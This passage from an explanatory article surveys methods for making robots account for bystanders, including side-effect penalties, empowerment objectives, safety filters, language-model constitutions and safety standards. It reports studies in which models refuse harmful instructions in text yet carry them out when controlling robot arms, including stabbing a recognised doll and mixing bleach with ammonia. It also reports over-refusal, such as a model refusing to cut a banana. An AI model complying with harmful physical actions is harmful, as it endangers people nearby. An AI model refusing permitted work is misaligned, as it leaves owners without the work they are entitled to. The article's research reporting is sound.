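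An increase in reports wouldn't show that the robots were becoming more dangerous. Hu cites a market estimate that robot rental in China would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. With roughly ten times as much business, accidents could rise severalfold even if each show became safer. Engadget cites a forecast that the number of automated delivery vehicles in cities worldwide will grow from 28,000 in 2025 to 559,000 by 2035. If the injury rate per vehicle stayed the same, there would be 20 times as many injuries, but nobody can say how many that would be because nobody has counted the injuries of 2025.

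## Ways to put bystanders into the objective

The kick in Xiangyang happened because an operator misjudged a distance, so better scoring would not have prevented it. But when a planner compares options, designers can change how it scores them to account for bystanders. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and each needs somebody to supply information that the narrow objective left out.

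### A charge for moving the child

In the carpet example, the robot vacuum scored highest by pushing the child aside, and a penalty for contact only made it switch to crowding her. The designer could instead subtract 3 points whenever the robot makes the child leave her place, by any means. At 0.05 points per second, this penalty equals a minute of the robot's time.

| Option | No charge | Charge of 3 | Charge of 0.3 | Charge of 3, task points × 10 |
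|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Crowd the child | 0.75 | −2.25 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Return later | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Skip the spot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty of 3, pushing and crowding both score below zero, and returning later beats them with 0.5. The designer didn't have to anticipate crowding, because the penalty applies to the result, whatever the method. The penalty still doesn't cover waiting in the doorway, which scores 0.6 and leaves the child where she was, with no way out.

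Any penalty above 0.5 would have stopped the pushing, so a penalty of 3 leaves a wide margin as long as the rest of the score stays the same. The last column shows what happens if a "cleaning priority" setting in the vacuum's app multiplies the points for floor and time by ten. Pushing then scores highest again, and an owner in a hurry could cause this without ever seeing the penalty that protects the child.

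The robot's behaviour therefore depends on who chooses the value, which is 3 here. The supplier has never met the child, and her parents might choose 300 instead. The manager of a café where customers' children sit on the floor might choose 0.3, because he benefits from the clean floor and the children are the ones who get shoved.

The charge also requires the software to work out whether the robot made her leave. Children leave carpets for their own reasons.

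### Penalties for changing the surroundings

Several older methods charge the robot for any change it makes, so that nobody has to list children, vases and walls separately. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, summarise a version by Krakovna and colleagues from 2019. The robot's reward becomes

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*, *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the robot's action and *s*′ is a baseline state to compare it with. The function *d* measures how far apart the two are, and *β* sets how much that matters.

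Krakovna and colleagues considered three baselines, and each has its own trouble with a child in the room:

- The first is the state at the start. If the child crawls off to fetch a toy, the robot loses points for it, and it could even score better by keeping her where she is.
- The second is the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing since the start. This is the right comparison for the 3-point charge, but it requires a prediction of what a toddler would have done for several minutes.
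- The third is the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing in the latest step. That needs only a short prediction, but it can miss crowding. The robot drives up to the child and stops, and three seconds later she scrambles away. At that moment the robot was doing nothing anyway, so *d* is zero.

The choice of the measure *d* also matters. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures the average loss in the robot's ability to reach other states. A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in how well the robot could pursue other rewards. A later method rewards the robot for staying able to do future tasks. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that all of these measure the robot's own abilities. A robot parked in a doorway keeps all its abilities even if a child behind it can't get through.

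The evidence comes from simulations, mostly in gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares, like a board game. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the inventors of relative reachability acknowledge it is hard to apply in anything more complex. The results also depend heavily on the baseline, and the method may penalise changes that people like.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a method in which the robot assumes it must not change anything it is unsure about. If it can't find a plan that leaves these things alone, it asks a human which of them it may change. In an extended version, the robot stops working if it can't avoid a side effect. That seems a good rule for a robot vacuum facing a toddler, but the human who answers the robot's questions would normally be the owner rather than a bystander.

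### The task first, with some slack

The same group proposed putting the task first and giving up a limited amount of it to avoid side effects. The software calculates the best score *V*\* that the robot could get for the task. It then looks for the plan with the fewest side effects among all plans whose score *V* satisfies

*V*\* − *V* ≤ *δ*.

The allowance *δ* is called the slack. In the carpet example, pushing has the best task score, 1.0. With a slack of 0.3, the robot may push or crowd, and it picks whichever is less bad for the child. With a slack of 0.5, it may also return later, which is better for her than either.

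Setting the slack is easier than setting the charge, because the owner only has to decide how much cleaning he is willing to lose, not how many points to deduct for a shove. The slack applies to the whole job, so if cleaning the flat is worth 40 points, a slack of half a point is just over 1% of the total.

The robot in this method starts out knowing nothing about side effects and learns about them from people's feedback. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) simulated a robot pushing a box across a room with a rug and a vase. A human approved or disapproved its actions, and the robot stopped using the disapproved ones. Side effects hardly fell, because the robot often replaced a disapproved action with another that was just as bad, much as the vacuum replaced pushing with crowding. It did better when it used the feedback to predict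 which other actions people would dislike.

Slack gives no protection once it runs out. If returning later would use slightly more slack than *δ* allows, the robot shoves the child, however badly that might hurt her. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that the approach is unsuitable for safety-critical consequences because the task takes priority. They add that the side-effect methods in their survey generally target harm that is significant but not safety-critical, so these methods are meant for harms like a blocked aisle rather than a broken leg.

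### Counting what other people lose

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues score the effect on others directly. While the robot works, it earns *α*₁*r*, its ordinary reward multiplied by a weight. In the last step it also earns

*γ* × *α*₂ × Σ P(*V*) × *V*(*s*′).

Here *s*′ is the state the robot leaves the world in, and *V*(*s*′) estimates how well someone else will do from there. The robot doesn't know exactly what others want, so it averages over several possible *V*, weighting each by its probability P(*V*). The discount factor *γ* works as in the navigation rewards. The weights *α*₁ and *α*₂ are "caring coefficients". If *α*₂ is zero, the result is the ordinary narrow objective.

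Another version counts other people's rewards while everyone is acting at once, which is closer to a shop or a pavement. In a gridworld test, two software agents each needed the only key to a workshop to build a box. Every step cost a point, so less negative scores are better:

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score | First agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
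| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other go first |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and leaves the second agent 90 points better off, so it is worthwhile for the first agent at any weight above 1/90 on the second agent's score. Letting the other go first lowers the first agent's score by 8 points and gains the second agent 8, so it is worthwhile only at weights above 1. A tiny weight can therefore prevent most of the harm when being considerate barely lowers the agent's own score.

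In the carpet example, this objective splits the 3 into how much the child loses when she has to move, which somebody could at least study, and how much weight her loss gets, which somebody has to decide. If she loses 3 points and the owner sets her weight to 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the robot pushes.

Consideration for one person can also harm another. In one illustration, an agent with a garden loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. A second agent that gives the owner's losses a weight of 1 walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too. A delivery robot that weighted the shop's customers ten times as heavily as passers-by might similarly park in front of somebody's wheelchair.

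Even with fixed weights, the designer has to decide how to combine people's interests. In another illustration, an agent can leave a doll anywhere for the others to play with. If it maximises their average benefit, it moves the doll closer to most of them. If it maximises the benefit to the worst-off agent, it moves the doll closer to whoever is farthest away. If it only avoids making others worse off, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one of them.

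These demonstrations were run in simulation, without people. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to obtain realistic estimates of what others value, and they acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. They also warn that the main version can give a robot a reason never to finish, because it can avoid the final assessment by continuing. They say this version suits settings such as a household robot working while the residents are out, when there are the fewest bystanders.

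An earlier method estimated another agent's reward by calculating the reward the robot would receive in that agent's position. This works only if the robot and the other agent share some goals. A robot vacuum rewarded for cleaning, for example, would estimate that a child benefits mostly from a dirty carpet.

### Keeping people's options open

Nobody needs to know what a bystander wants if the robot leaves her free to do it. Empowerment measures this freedom as the mutual information between a person's actions and where she ends up, which is how much an observer can learn about the result from her choice of action.

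Suppose the child can crawl in four directions and is equally likely to choose each. If all four are free, her choice fully determines where she ends up, and her empowerment is 2 bits. If the robot blocks two directions, choosing either of those leaves her where she is, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If it blocks all four, her empowerment is zero. The 3-point penalty missed the case where the robot waits in the doorway, but this also lowers her empowerment if the calculation covers enough moves for her to reach the door.

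Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot on

0.75 × (people's empowerment) + 0.25 × (the standard navigation reward).

They compared it with Chen and colleagues' robot in 500 simulated runs among five pedestrians:

| | Chen and colleagues' robot | Empowerment robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel time | 10.6 s | 10.9 s |
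| Pedestrians' average travel time | 10.7 s | 9.1 s |
| Collision rate | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Average distance from people | 0.41 m | 0.43 m |

The pedestrians also took 9.1 seconds when the robot was invisible to them and they couldn't react to it, so the empowerment robot did not measurably delay them. Chen and colleagues' robot had learned that people would avoid it, and it arrived 0.3 seconds sooner by delaying five pedestrians by a total of 8 seconds. The two robots kept almost the same distance from people, so a designer who measured only distance would have missed the difference in delay.

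Thirty people also tried the robots by steering one pedestrian in a simulator, and they rated the empowerment robot as the most social. Because the test was simulated, the worst the robot could do to these people was get in the way of the dot they steered on screen. The method assumed a fixed number of pedestrians and ignored how stationary objects affect them.

More freedom isn't always better for a toddler. Her empowerment is higher with the stair gate open.

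Whose freedom the robot protects also matters. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained software assistants to help one user in a gridworld that also contained a bystander. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Some assistants stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander did not help the user.

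The highest figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. The lowest came from an assistant that had the same abilities but maximised the user's empowerment, so the objective made a large difference here. These percentages don't measure how often this would happen in real places. The grids had only 25 squares, and the program that generated them deliberately boxed in the user while keeping the bystander's route clear, which left the bystander with more to lose.

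Yang and colleagues then had an assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the user-only assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one improved the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user got significantly less done. The sum weighted both people equally, but the researchers say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise, which leaves open who should choose the weights.

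### Costs learned from how people walk

A designer could estimate the numbers in the objective from recordings of how people walk around each other, instead of choosing them by hand. A common method, inverse reinforcement learning, is based on the assumption that people are more likely to take paths that score higher. The software then searches for the numbers that make the recorded paths most likely.

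Suppose people take a 4-second detour to avoid walking between two friends who are talking, but walk between them if the detour would take 10 seconds. If a robot loses 0.05 points for each second of delay, the matching penalty for interrupting the friends is between 0.2 and 0.5 points. Nobody had to choose that number, and it reflects local manners. The same approach could teach a robot to slow down early or shift to one side, which the airport robots failed to do.

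An early system of this kind, *SocioSense* (2017), classified each pedestrian's behaviour as it changed over time. It used these classifications to predict where pedestrians would walk and to keep the robot out of their personal space. Van der Heiden and colleagues note that learning from demonstrations takes a lot of data because human movement is so uncertain.

Recordings are least informative about the worst harms. If nobody ever shoves a toddler aside and the longest anyone waits for one is 20 seconds, the data show only that the penalty for shoving should be at least that of a 20-second wait, or 1 point. The right penalty could be 3 points or 300. The recordings also show people, who can apologise, see a child's face and stop within a step. A gap that is polite for a shopper to leave may be dangerous for a heavier scrubber.

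People can also correct a robot directly, but one correction has many possible explanations. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) give the example that dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge and lengthens its path, so the software may learn the wrong preference. They propose keeping the robot's movement fixed and letting the person move objects in a virtual scene until the movement is acceptable. The object that moved is then the only possible explanation for the correction.

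In their test, a cup stood next to a laptop, and only the laptop mattered. No model learned this from corrections to the arm, but one learned it from edits to the scene. The researchers made all the edits themselves and left a study with users to future work. A parent could perhaps use such a tool to show a vacuum that the child matters and the teddy bear beside her doesn't, but somebody would still have to do this for visiting children.

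### Limits that no score can outweigh

All these methods either give harm a finite penalty or limit how much task performance the robot will give up to avoid it, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the harm. A hard constraint, as in the dynamic window approach, rules out the harm regardless of the gain. A safety filter is a separate program that applies such a constraint to any planner, changing a command only if it would lead towards contact.

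Many recent filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. If *u* is the command, the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

minimise (*u* − *u*planned)², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k* × *h*.

The condition lets *h* shrink quickly when the robot is far from the limit, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once it reaches the limit. The filter leaves a safe command unchanged and otherwise makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition.

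Suppose the robot must stay half a metre from a seated child, so that *h* is the gap minus 0.5 metres, and *k* is 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away and 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and it must stop at half a metre. If the child runs towards it at 2 metres per second, the filter makes it reverse at 0.5 metres per second when she is 2 metres away. If a shelf behind the robot stops it from reversing, no command satisfies the condition.

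This simple version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *VertexCBF*, trained a neural network to estimate a better *h*, the smallest clearance the robot will ever have if it avoids collisions as well as it can from now on. With this *h*, a robot that is still a metre away but can no longer avoid a collision counts as unsafe.

In simulated checks of the filter they later put on a robot, 0.16% of the situations it classed as safe led to a violation, and 2.35% of those it classed as unsafe were actually safe. In ten trials with the real robot, one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed its path, and it never hit anyone. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even a robot that hit somebody in a quarter of such encounters would get through ten without a collision about 6% of the time.

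The estimate of *h* dipped slightly below zero while people were passing. Derajić and colleagues attribute this to wheel slip, delays and noisy detection of the pedestrians. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), apparently describing the same trials, explains that no collision followed because training had treated the robot and the pedestrians as 5 centimetres larger than they were.

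A "hard" constraint may not prevent every collision. Derajić and colleagues let their filter violate the constraint, with a penalty, so that it could always find a solution. *Can I join you?* (2026), on humanoids that reposition themselves in a group, allows no such violations, but its robots have limited acceleration. It describes its filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions.

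The filter in *Can I join you?* corrects only the autonomous robots and leaves a remotely steered one to its operator, so a filter like it would not have changed the operator's commands in Xiangyang. In principle, a filter can check commands from any source, including an operator or a dance script, which no change to a planner's objective can do. But checking a kick requires calculating where every part of the leg will go, and Derajić and colleagues say their method may be too slow for a complete humanoid.

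A filter's main limitation is that it protects only people it has detected. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, trained a filter that uses only a forward-facing camera and the robot's speed. It learned in simulation by copying a more powerful filter that had access to the position of everything. They made the more powerful filter ignore the simulated human unless that person had appeared in one of the last three camera images, because the camera-based filter couldn't have detected them otherwise. If a child approaches from behind, neither the robot's score nor the filter takes the child into account.

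Yoo and colleagues' filter also allows for errors in the person's estimated speed, and assumes that people change pace more readily than direction. That assumption seems reasonable for commuters but doubtful for toddlers. They report fewer collisions in simulation and with a real robot.

Other tests have been much simpler than a busy supermarket. *CN-CBF* (2026) used simulated pedestrians. *Point Cloud-Based Control Barrier Functions for Model Predictive Control in Safety-Critical Navigation* (2025) used a real person walking at about 1.2 metres per second near a small robot limited to 0.3 metres per second. A robot that slow can do little to get out of a person's way, but it also can't do much damage.

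In the carpet example, a half-metre limit rules out pushing the child whatever the reward, even with "cleaning priority" switched on. It still allows the robot to hover 51 centimetres from her until she leaves, or to wait in the doorway. A robot could combine a filter against contact with a score for everything milder. Somebody still has to choose the distance limit and *k*. A *k* of 4 allows the simple robot above to approach the child at 2 metres per second from a metre away.

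### Changing the room instead of the robot

An owner who can't reprogram a vacuum can still put up a stair gate. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this environment shaping. The robot plans its task as usual, without knowing about side effects, and shares examples of its intended routes. A person then looks for the change to the room with the highest value of

(reduction in side effects) − (cost of the change).

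The robot plans again in the changed room. The person keeps the change only if the side effects have decreased and the robot can still do its task within the allowed slack. If each cleaning run harms the child by 3 points, and a gate that prevents this harm takes 30 points' worth of money and effort, the harm prevented offsets the money and effort after ten runs.

In the simulated room with the rug and the vase, a simulated person could choose from 24 changes, such as covering the rug or moving the vase into a corner. After seeing at most five of the robot's routes, the person could pick a change that avoided the side effects without altering the robot's plan. In a separate driving simulation with up to 300 vehicles, filling potholes or lowering speed limits helped every vehicle at once, whereas feedback required someone to supervise each one.

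Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people online about whether they would do this, and analysed 180 valid responses for each of two scenarios. In one, a household robot sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. About 77% said they would tolerate this, and 74% were willing to put up a protective sheet. Of those willing, 64% (just under half of all respondents) would pay $10 for the sheet. In the other scenario, a self-driving car gave its passengers a bumpy ride over potholes, and 92.5% were willing to install a sensor that would limit its speed.

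These people were answering hypothetical questions about damage to their own walls and their own comfort, so their answers don't show how much trouble a café owner would take to protect other people's children. The method also assumes that side effects aren't safety-critical and that someone can rearrange the place. A delivery company can't widen the pavement, though a supermarket can move a display that hides children from a scrubber.

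Under the formula, moving the bystander can also be the better option. A playpen costs less than a stair gate and keeps the child off the carpet, so the vacuum no longer disturbs her. Whether that counts as a solution depends on whether the person comparing the options considers her wish to get out.

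## Language models as a source of social judgement

Stair gates, penalties, weights and distance limits only prevent harms that somebody thought of in advance. A newer proposal is to use a language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of human writing and often pictures, to supply what the designer forgot. Because people have written a great deal about queues, hot drinks and toddlers, the model can often infer that a cleaner shouldn't mop through a queue or pass hot coffee over a child's head, even if nobody gave it either rule.

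Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call this kind of common sense "semantic safety". It covers far too many cases to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or pointing a knife at anyone. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, note that conventional collision avoidance misses such cases, because a robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still lower a phone into water. The gap in the queue at the airport café was also free floor, so collision avoidance would not rule it out as a path.

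### From a camera image to the wheels

For navigation, researchers mostly use vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. A cleaning robot with such a model might approach the café queue like this:

1. The robot sends the model a few camera images and an instruction, such as "clean the floor by the counter".
2. The model returns a judgement, for example that three people are queuing and the robot should go around them.
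3. Other software turns this into costs on the robot's map, so that the gap between two customers becomes expensive to cross.
4. The conventional planner picks a path using those costs, and motor control follows it.
5. The laser scanner and the protective stop work as before, without waiting for the model.

The robot needs this division into two layers because the models are slow. *LISN* (2025) measured about 1.75 seconds per answer for an earlier system, VLM-Social-Nav, and about 5 milliseconds per step for its own planning loop. A child running at 2 metres per second covers 3.5 metres while the robot waits 1.75 seconds for an answer.

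The robot in *G2-Nav* (2026) works with a delay of 4 seconds. It sends the model three images taken a second apart and gets back the area it may drive in and a social score for each object. In a test on recordings, the model kept 82% of its benefit on one measure and 81% on another despite a 4-second delay. The laser scanner kept marking people as obstacles, so an outdated answer didn't switch off collision avoidance. Such a small loss seems plausible for queues, which last for minutes, but the result is less reassuring for a child who has just let go of her mother's hand, because she may move before the answer arrives.

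Simulations can completely hide a language model's delay. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for robots that follow spoken or written directions pause the simulator while the model computes. The simulated pedestrians stop moving during the pause, so these benchmarks don't penalize a model for taking ten seconds instead of a tenth of a second.

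A robot also needs spatial reasoning to apply social rules, for example to tell where a queue ends. In *HRIBench* (2025), models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify people and showed a general understanding of good social navigation, but the models tested struggled with spatial reasoning. Those models are now old. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), a vision-language model helped choose the path, and the robot avoided both collisions and intrusions into what the paper calls social zones. Some behaviours of the comparison methods may also have reduced intrusions, but only by keeping the robot from reaching its goal in time.

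### Rules in plain English

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that the software places before every request to the language model. Sermanet and colleagues recall that roboticists in 2009 dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because nobody could program rules written in English. Developers can now put such rules directly into a language model's prompt.

Under one of their constitutions, the robot must put other people's safety and well-being before its own goals. If the model applied this to the child on the carpet, the vacuum would come back later, and nobody would have to choose a penalty of 3 points. Under another, the robot must move slowly and predictably near people, but no speed is given, so an engineer still has to set one.

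Sermanet and colleagues generated most of the rules and test questions automatically. They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices and had a model propose a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change, and the model wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. In one example, a child watches a recycling robot, and the bad instruction is to ignore the child and crush the rubbish. Other questions came from hospital injury reports. People then voted on which instructions were undesirable. The resulting test is called the ASIMOV benchmark.

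Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human votes 83.6% of the time. With the best constitution, it agreed 87.7% of the time in ordinary use. The paper's headline figure for that constitution is lower, at 84.3%, because it averages ordinary use with a test in which the prompt told the model to swap good and bad.

Even that gain of about 4 points comes from comparing answers to two different questions. Without a constitution, the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, but with one it only had to judge whether the instruction broke a rule, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is less ambiguous. With only Asimov's three laws as its constitution, the model scored 85.1%. The best constitution ran to almost 300,000 characters, and reading it adds to the delay.

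Suppose a household robot receives 200 instructions a day, one of which would hurt somebody, and its model misjudges 12% of harmful instructions and 12% of harmless ones. It would refuse about 24 harmless instructions a day and carry out the harmful one about every eighth day. Everyday instructions are probably easier to judge than the benchmark's, so errors should be less frequent in practice. Still, in a live demonstration the model rejected an instruction to cut a banana on the grounds that bananas are fragile. Owners whose robots refuse harmless instructions are likely to look for a less restrictive constitution.

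Sermanet and colleagues want people to review the rules and adapt them to each site. A factory might tell its robots to freeze whenever anyone is near, a rule that would make a hospital robot useless. Adapting the rules is sensible, but the factory or hospital makes the changes, and visitors still have no say. The researchers also state that their constitutions are for research only.

The companion paper *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) tested the same model on dilemmas from science fiction. Agreement with human raters rose from 79.4% (150 of 189 answers) without a constitution to 95.8% (181 of 189) with the best one. These figures include only answers on which all three raters agreed. The question again changed between the two conditions. In the main results table, the 95.8% is for Asimov's three laws after one automatic amendment.

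In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Gemini rejected such plans when choosing among written answers, and Sermanet and colleagues argue from this that a broadly capable machine would have too much common sense to misread its goal so badly. If they are right, a robot clever enough to devise ways of getting a child off the carpet would also understand that its owner didn't want that. But a model's choice among written answers may not show how it would act when controlling a robot.

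### Saying no and doing it anyway

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of September 2025 on the second version of the ASIMOV benchmark and found that they were better at describing a danger than at dealing with it. Three large models correctly picked the most likely injury in a written scene in 92.3% of cases on average, but the top models scored 74% when asked how a particular action would change the risk. Accuracy at recognising risks fell by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 when the models were given video instead of text.

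The models also had to identify the last moment when somebody could have prevented the injury in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a running child to cover 1.5 metres. More computing time for reasoning helped the models follow safety constraints, but a robot beside a toddler can't always wait for it. The smaller, faster models that could run on the robot itself generally scored lower.

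Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested the gap directly with seven much newer models. They used five harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup, and stabbing "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The instructions stayed the same while the model's means of responding changed:

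| What the model had to do | Refused |
|---|---|
| Explain the steps to a user in text | 73% |
| Write a plan as the robot's controller | 84% |
| Write code for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Steer a simulated gripper using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Steer a real gripper (six models, 612 trials) | 18% |

Models writing a plan refused to put a lithium power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples, while models steering the simulated gripper never refused. Both were given the same list of objects, so a failure to tell what was on the table can't explain the difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but carried on in every trial with the real robot.

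Three of the models also controlled the real robot by setting its joint angles, and refused more often, in 41% of 252 trials. The way a model controls the robot can therefore change the model's behaviour a good deal, for reasons that are mostly unclear.

The failures on the physical robot had several causes. Two models failed to detect the doll, describing it as something like a bag. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read the ammonia and bleach labels in 21 of 22 trials and tried to pour in 18 of those. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the doll three times and still stabbed it. This last kind of failure undermines the paperclip argument, since the same model had refused in text.

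In about half of the doll refusals made before the robot moved, the model refused because the doll might be a real infant. A real child might therefore fare better than the doll, provided the model recognises her. But only 12 of 214 refusals came after the robot had started moving, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first image. The models seem to check for harm only once, at the beginning, although bystanders often arrive later.

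Sun and colleagues used one wording per task and few trials per combination, and no person was near the knife. *Inspect Robots* (2026) ran six models on four of the five tasks and found that four of the models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. Refusing a harmful order is also a different skill from noticing a person while carrying out a harmless order.

The RoboRisk benchmark, which Zhu, Zhao and colleagues introduced with LEASH, comes closer to that. It has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot. Some are innocent requests in a dangerous setting. For example, the robot has to move a cleaver around someone's arm, or a cat jumps into the laundry basket while the robot is carrying a dumbbell to it. In a two-part task, the robot first moves a hot pan and is then told to put it in the user's hands.

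Six leading models of autumn 2026 caused harm in 9% to 77% of runs. "Harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over a hand. Of the 105 tasks, 14 test resistance to planted instructions, which is a separate problem. The highest rate, 76.92%, matches 10 out of 13, so it probably comes from the small set of physical tasks.

Some models coped well with simulated people but became so cautious around real ones that they struggled to do the task. A supplier who tested only in simulation would miss this problem.

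LEASH uses a second model to score the instruction, each proposed action and each step that can't be undone, such as opening the gripper, and blocks anything that scores too low. It resembles a safety filter based on meaning instead of distance. Each check took about 20 seconds with a general-purpose model, and a task needed at least ten checks, which adds more than three minutes. Zhu and colleagues therefore used faster models that return only a score. With these checks, four of the six models caused no harm on the physical robot. Thirteen tasks are too few to show that the harm rate is close to zero, but the result is encouraging.

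### Whose manners the model learns

Human writing also contains prejudice. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested language models for direct discrimination in robot tasks such as choosing how close to come to someone, which facial expression to show, and how to help in a rescue or at home. A fixed discomfort distance may be too short, but it is the same for everybody, whereas one set by a language model could depend on who the robot is passing.

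They also cite earlier work on a robotics algorithm that identified images of Black people as human less often than images of other people. Any rule about keeping clear of humans then protects Black people less. Their warning that such robots accept harmful instructions fits what Sun and colleagues found two years later with far more capable models.

Developers mostly address such concerns by adding layers to the system. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines reasoning about safety before acting with separate low-level systems, for example for collision avoidance. In its successor, one model reasons and plans, and another below it moves the robot. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that the reasoning model can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the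 reasoning model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when uncertain. This addresses the weakness of the earlier question-and-answer tests, but the announcement gives no scores.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* makes more cautious claims about robots stopping for people, calling the feature "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A buyer who wants a robot to stop dependably near children still needs a separate safety-rated system.

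### A humanoid in the living room

The American-Norwegian company 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO and relies partly on people to supply the social judgement the robot lacks. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body to make contact safer. For jobs it hasn't learned, an employee in the United States steers it through a virtual-reality headset.

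According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, NEO did nothing on its own during a day of press tests in 2025. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has promised that NEO will do most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X regards remote control as a short-term stage.

A remote operator knows not to carry hot tea over a toddler, but several of 1X's safeguards protect privacy more than a child's safety. The owner must approve the operator's connection, lights on the robot's head show that someone is connected, and the company promises to blur people in the picture, which may also hide a frightened face. The cameras are at about adult eye height, so a small child at the robot's feet could be hard to see. The operator in Xiangyang misjudged his distance even while standing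 in the same room.

The owner can also mark rooms that NEO must not enter, but this protects a baby only while she is in one of them. 1X blocks all cooking at first, a crude rule that prevents many ways of scalding a child without relying on anybody's judgement. NEO could still spill a hot drink, since one of the company's videos shows it taking a mug from someone and carrying it to the kitchen.

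Remote control adds a danger if the connection fails. SlashGear mentions a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera in December after its operator apparently disconnected. NEO weighs less than many humanoids, but twice as much as the child dummy in the crash tests.

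## Safety standards and rules for robots near people

A robot's protective stop has to work whether or not its planner or language model has interpreted the scene correctly. Suppliers call such a stop "safety-rated" if the whole system, from the sensor to the brakes, is built to the reliability set out in a safety standard. Standards are voluntary, but suppliers have more reason to follow them when a law refers to them or a supermarket chain asks for proof of compliance before it buys a floor scrubber.

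### From a hazard to a required reliability

Most machine standards follow the method of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each one, reduces the risks that are too high and checks the result. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of the main international standard for these machines, applies this method to hazards such as collisions, batteries and tipping over. For most hazards, the manufacturer works through three kinds of measure in a fixed order:

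1. Safer design, such as a rounded edge or a lower top speed.
2. Safeguards, such as a protective stop.
3. Information, such as a warning label or a page in the manual.

This order suits bystanders because the first two kinds protect people who know nothing about the robot, including toddlers, who can't read a manual.

If a safeguard relies on electronics, the manufacturer also has to work out how reliable it must be. Under the draft, this depends on how severe the injury could be, how probable it is and whether the person could avoid it. ISO 13849-1, a standard on which the draft relies, turns similar judgements into a required performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). For a serious injury, the levels are:

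| How often someone is exposed | Can the person avoid the harm? | Required level | Dangerous failures allowed per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom | Possibly | c | Fewer than 3 |
| Seldom | Hardly | d | Fewer than 1 |
| Often | Possibly | d | Fewer than 1 |
| Often | Hardly | e | Fewer than 0.1 |

If 10,000 heavy scrubbers each worked 3,000 hours a year among shoppers, the fleet would run for 30 million hours a year. Level d would allow up to 30 dangerous failures a year across the fleet, and level e up to three. After such a failure, the stop would not work when needed, so someone would be hurt only if they were in the robot's way before staff noticed the fault.

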